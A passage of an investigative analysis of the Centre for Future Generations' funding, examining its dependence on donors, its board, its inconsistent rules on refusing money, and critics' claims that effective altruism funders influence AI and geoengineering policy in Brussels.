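CFG has a similar structure, with an association in Brussels that depends on a foundation in another country. Under the single registration principle, one entry should cover both bodies, and its budget should be close to the €7.28 million in the annual report. CFG would then have to name any outside donor above the 10% threshold. If the entry covered only the Belgian association, CFG could correctly name Stichting CFG as the main contributor, and the foundation's donors would not appear.

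## Judging independence from donors

Even a complete list of donors would not show how much influence they have over CFG's work. Readers can look for signs of influence in how much CFG depends on one donor, who sits on its boards, whether it follows its own funding rules, and whether it held its positions before it received the grants.

### Dependence on one donor

In its policy plan for 2026 to 2028, the Centre for Future Generations says it would "ultimately like" no single donor to provide more than half of its yearly income, and that this may take time. This suggests that one donor still provided that much when the board approved the plan in November 2025, or had until recently.

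Nobody outside CFG can calculate the present share, because only three amounts for 2025 are public: ARIA's award (about €600,000 for the first seven months, if ARIA paid evenly), Giving Green's $150,000 and the ACX grant of €25,613. Together they come to roughly €750,000, or 13% of that year's income. CFG has not published how much each of its other donors gave.

*Think tanks in Brussels* (Blum, 2026), a study of 21 think tanks written for the French government's planning commission, also describes CFG as dependent on very few donors, with "two Dutch foundations" providing most of its money. Blum does not name them or give amounts. If these are the two seed funders, Tanka is Dutch, which would make its directors easier to trace.

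Blum also ranks 20 of the think tanks by the diversity of their funding. CFG comes 16th, with a score of 0.017 out of 1. The score is the average of the number of funders and the number of funder types, each scaled from 0 (the lowest in the sample) to 1 (the highest). Blum counts three funders for CFG, all of one type. Bruegel, an economics think tank with 60 funders of five types, scores 1.

In October 2025, CFG listed ten donors, one of them a public agency. By the same formula, that list would raise its score to about 0.20 and put it in 11th place. But a $30,000 grant counts as much as the seed money in this formula, so CFG's score would rise that far even if one foundation still paid for nearly everything.

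In CFG's favour, its seed money covered baseline costs for five years. Blum writes that untied, diversified or multi-year funding is generally considered best for unbiased research, and an organisation with five years of secure funding has less reason to please a donor every year. But those five years end in 2026 or 2027, and Blum also warns that donors gain leverage when a think tank depends on a single source or constantly has to renew its funding.

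CFG could meet its target and still depend heavily on a few donors, for example if two donors each provided 45% of its income. The target also covers only income, and in 2025 CFG spent another €1.7 million from a reserve built from earlier core funding. Its early donors therefore paid for more of that year's work than their share of the year's income shows.

Some Brussels organisations publish enough for readers to calculate such shares themselves. The European Policy Centre, a think tank, reports on its *Financing* page that it had an income of €5,822,087 in 2025. Stiftung Mercator gave €436,135 (7.5%), the King Baudouin Foundation gave €400,000 and the energy company Equinor gave €290,000. The think tank also publishes its audited accounts and a list of contributions above €3,000. With the same threshold, CFG would have to list even the ACX grant, whereas the EU Transparency Register requires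 it to name only donors who gave more than about €558,000.

Transparency International EU, an anti-corruption group, lists the amount, purpose and years of each of its eleven current grants. The largest is €304,481 from the Adessium Foundation for 2026 and 2027, which averages about 15% of the group's yearly budget of around €1 million.

Publishing amounts does not make either organisation more independent than CFG. Equinor is an oil and gas producer, and Transparency International EU has a grant of £92,221 from the Google Charitable Fund, while CFG's October 2025 list includes no companies. But readers can see how large those contributions are and take them into account, which they can't do for CFG's main donors.

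### Who sits on the boards

Steven Schuurman, whose own philanthropy provided part of the seed money, chairs the board of Stichting CFG. He and his co-founder, Laurens de Groot, are also the only board members of the Belgian association, which employs the Brussels staff. Schuurman represents the Stichting on that board.

The Dutch board is broader. In November 2025 its other members were Cressida Pollock, the secretary, and Professor Ian Goldin, the treasurer. CFG planned to add de Groot and one more person during 2026. In its July 2026 annual report, CFG lists these four as its board and says it has found a new member, whom it does not name.

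CFG can point out that all directors of the Dutch body have equal votes, so Schuurman can't outvote the others. It also excludes the founder from the allowances that other directors may receive. Neither the policy plan nor the annual report links Goldin or de Groot to a donor.

Pollock led the Quadrature Climate Foundation, a major climate funder, for its first three years, according to *Cressida Pollock*, a profile on the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) website. In *Who Funds and Who Pays*, Sanborn and Sapinski (2026) identify Quadrature and ARIA as the main sources of money for SRM, based on payments of known size. Pollock's past role is weak evidence of donor influence because Quadrature is not on CFG's October 2025 list and has made no known grant to CFG.

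Schuurman's position as chair raises more doubt. The board chooses its own members, appoints the chief executive and oversees strategy and programmes. The chief executive can commit CFG to spending only up to €50,000 on his own authority. The board also decided to move the advanced AI work to Arq, so it has power over which subjects CFG studies. Schuurman's foundation helped fund CFG, which may need his support again, so he could have great influence on such decisions even though he has only one vote. There is no evidence that he has used his position to change a publication.

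Neither the policy plan nor the annual report contains a conflict-of-interest policy or a rule on whether donors may see or change work before CFG publishes it. The plan refers to internal regulations on the chief executive's duties and powers, which may cover such matters but are not on its list of published documents. The board promises to assess its main risks from 2026 onwards, and names risks to CFG's mission, finances and legal compliance, but does not mention donor influence. Transparency International EU, by comparison, says it reviews the source and terms of all potential support before accepting it.

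It would be worth asking CFG whether Schuurman withdraws when the board discusses money from Dreamery, his foundation, and whether any donor sees drafts.

### Whether CFG keeps to its own rules

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) has published at least three versions of its rule on which money it refuses. On its funding page, CFG rules out "primary funding" from governments and corporations, and any funding from political parties. The rule on its *Our mission* page is looser, excluding only "primary" funding from parties as well. The version in its September 2026 notice about Effectief Geven omits the word "primary".

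| Published version | Governments and corporations | Political parties |
|---|---|---|
| Funding page and 2025 annual report | No "primary" funding | No funding |
| *Our mission* page | No "primary" support | No "primary" support |
| September 2026 notice | No funding | No funding |

ARIA's grant fits the first two versions. It equalled about 11% of CFG's 2025 income, or 4% counting only the money for CFG's own work.

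The September notice is harder to defend because the ARIA project was still running when CFG published it. The statement is true only if ARIA does not count as part of government. Sanborn and Sapinski classify a body as governmental if nearly all its money comes from the state, however independently it operates, and they include ARIA. Their definition is more useful for readers who want to know whether CFG takes public money. CFG most likely dropped an important word when it shortened its usual rule for a press notice.

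Even with the word "primary" restored, the rule is vague, because "primary" could mean the largest source, more than half of income, or money for core costs. If it means more than half, CFG could take 49% of its income from a government or a technology company without breaking the rule. There is no sign that it has done anything like this.

The ban on party money raises a question about Dreamery, which has supported political parties in the past. CFG also refuses money from groups that "exist to further party political interests", but this does not necessarily exclude a foundation that funds parties as one of several activities. CFG discloses Dreamery's past support for parties on its own funding page, which counts in its favour, but it does not name the parties or give amounts and years. Those details would help readers judge how close Dreamery is to parties whose politicians CFG may be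 briefing.

### Whether the work came before the money

CFG took a public position on SRM before its first documented grant for the subject. In the International Center for Future Generations' *Why the EU Needs a Comprehensive Climate Security Strategy*, dated 12 September 2024, it asked the EU to adopt a strategy that would include an analysis of SRM. Giving Green announced its first grant that October, and ARIA's project began the following June.

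Giving Green wrote at the time that CFG argued neither for nor against using SRM. CFG's *Introducing SAFEGEOGOV*, which describes its ARIA project, is consistent with this. It promises scenarios and a range of governance options, not a "single blueprint". CFG has also criticised the commercial side of the field. Its *From moratorium to mandate*, a commentary on a statement by EU foreign ministers, warned that a start-up's plan to sell patented SRM technology to governments was turning the subject into a market.

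But CFG is not neutral about research. In its *Climate Interventions FAQ*, CFG "sees a need for carefully selected field experiments" with public involvement. It published the FAQ under its old name, the International Center for Future Generations, so the FAQ probably predates the ARIA grant. Critics who reject such experiments, such as Sanborn and Sapinski, see support for research as taking a side. Sanborn and Sapinski argue that small tests yield little useful data and create pressure for larger ones, and that the prospect of a technical fix can weaken efforts to cut emissions.

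ARIA is on the same side as CFG in that argument. Its programme pays for research on cooling methods, and ARIA allows small outdoor experiments where it considers them strictly necessary. It therefore has an interest in the recommendations of CFG's project on how such research should be governed. Sanborn and Sapinski's publisher, the Heinrich Böll Foundation, also has an interest, since it wants all funding for SRM to end.

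CFG's AI scenarios, published in June 2025, also came before the work the ACX grant paid for. In *AI scenarios for EU policymakers*, its request for further funding on Manifund, CFG set out its own plan and complained that other funders often had "restrictive requirements". It said it aimed to "build awareness and urgency" among policymakers about AI's rapid effects. That aim would appeal to donors who already consider AI urgent, even though one of the five scenarios describes slower progress.

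The order of events makes it unlikely that these donors' money changed CFG's opinions. But donors also choose organisations whose views they already like, and their money helps those organisations grow. A think tank may also pick a subject in the hope of a later grant. CFG gives no dates for most of its donors, including the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, so the order of events in those cases is unknown.

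### The dispute over effective altruism's influence

Critics of effective altruism argue that its funders have tilted AI policy towards catastrophic risks. Müller and Spielkamp make this argument in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that examines the social effects of automated systems. They say that effective altruism and longtermism receive "outsized resources" and draw attention away from harm that AI already causes.

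Müller and Spielkamp mainly object to a calculation that multiplies even a 1% chance of affecting almost endless future generations by the number of people involved, so that the result outweighs any harm limited to people alive today. They say such probabilities are personal judgements about unprecedented events. They also argue that the method gives too little weight to rights and justice, which are harder to quantify, though it looks neutral because everyone opposes extinction. They add that a focus on distant risks suits AI companies because it does not threaten their current business.

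As evidence of influence, Müller and Spielkamp cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety research, and a fellowship through which it placed someone with US senator Martin Heinrich. Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. These examples show money and access, but not that either changed a law, and the second concerns US rather than EU policy. They also don't compare the $336 million with spending on other AI policy work. AlgorithmWatch has a stake in the argument too, since it works on present-day harms and wants them to get more attention.

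The question has also come up in Brussels. MLex's *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?* presents effective altruism as competing to decide which risks take priority, with core parts of the EU's AI Act nearing enforcement. Only subscribers can read the full article and check whether it mentions CFG.

Others reply that researchers usually choose their projects first and look for funders afterwards. Blum accepts that this often happens and sees no strict causal link between funding and research. However, if more grants are available for some topics, think tanks as a group will produce more work on them, even if no researcher changes a conclusion. Blum calls this a "framing effect" and says it can occur where think tanks lack adequate governance. Blum gives the examples of foundations that support climate action and European integration, but does not measure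 the effect. The same reasoning could apply to effective altruist funders, though Blum does not test this.

CFG's finances can't show whether such a bias exists across Brussels. But of the $280,000 it is documented to have received from donors directly linked to effective altruism, $250,000 was for SRM and only $30,000 for AI.

CFG's AI work also covered both sides of the dispute. Its leading proposal was a CERN for AI, meant to take charge of "potentially dangerous" research. CFG also tracked how the EU enforces its existing data and digital laws, which is close to the accountability work that Müller and Spielkamp favour.

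No known critic of effective altruism's influence names CFG. Müller and Spielkamp do not mention it in their argument. Sanborn and Sapinski name it, but as a recipient of SRM money, and Blum focuses on its dependence on two foundations.

Critics also complain that Brussels think tanks rely on American money. According to Follow the Money's *The hidden U.S. influence on Europe’s policymaking*, a podcast about a journalistic investigation, the most influential ones get a third of their funding from US sources. Blum attributes much of that total to American think tanks that have offices in Brussels or work on the city from the United States. At least three of CFG's seven programme supporters are American, but CFG does not publish their share of its income.
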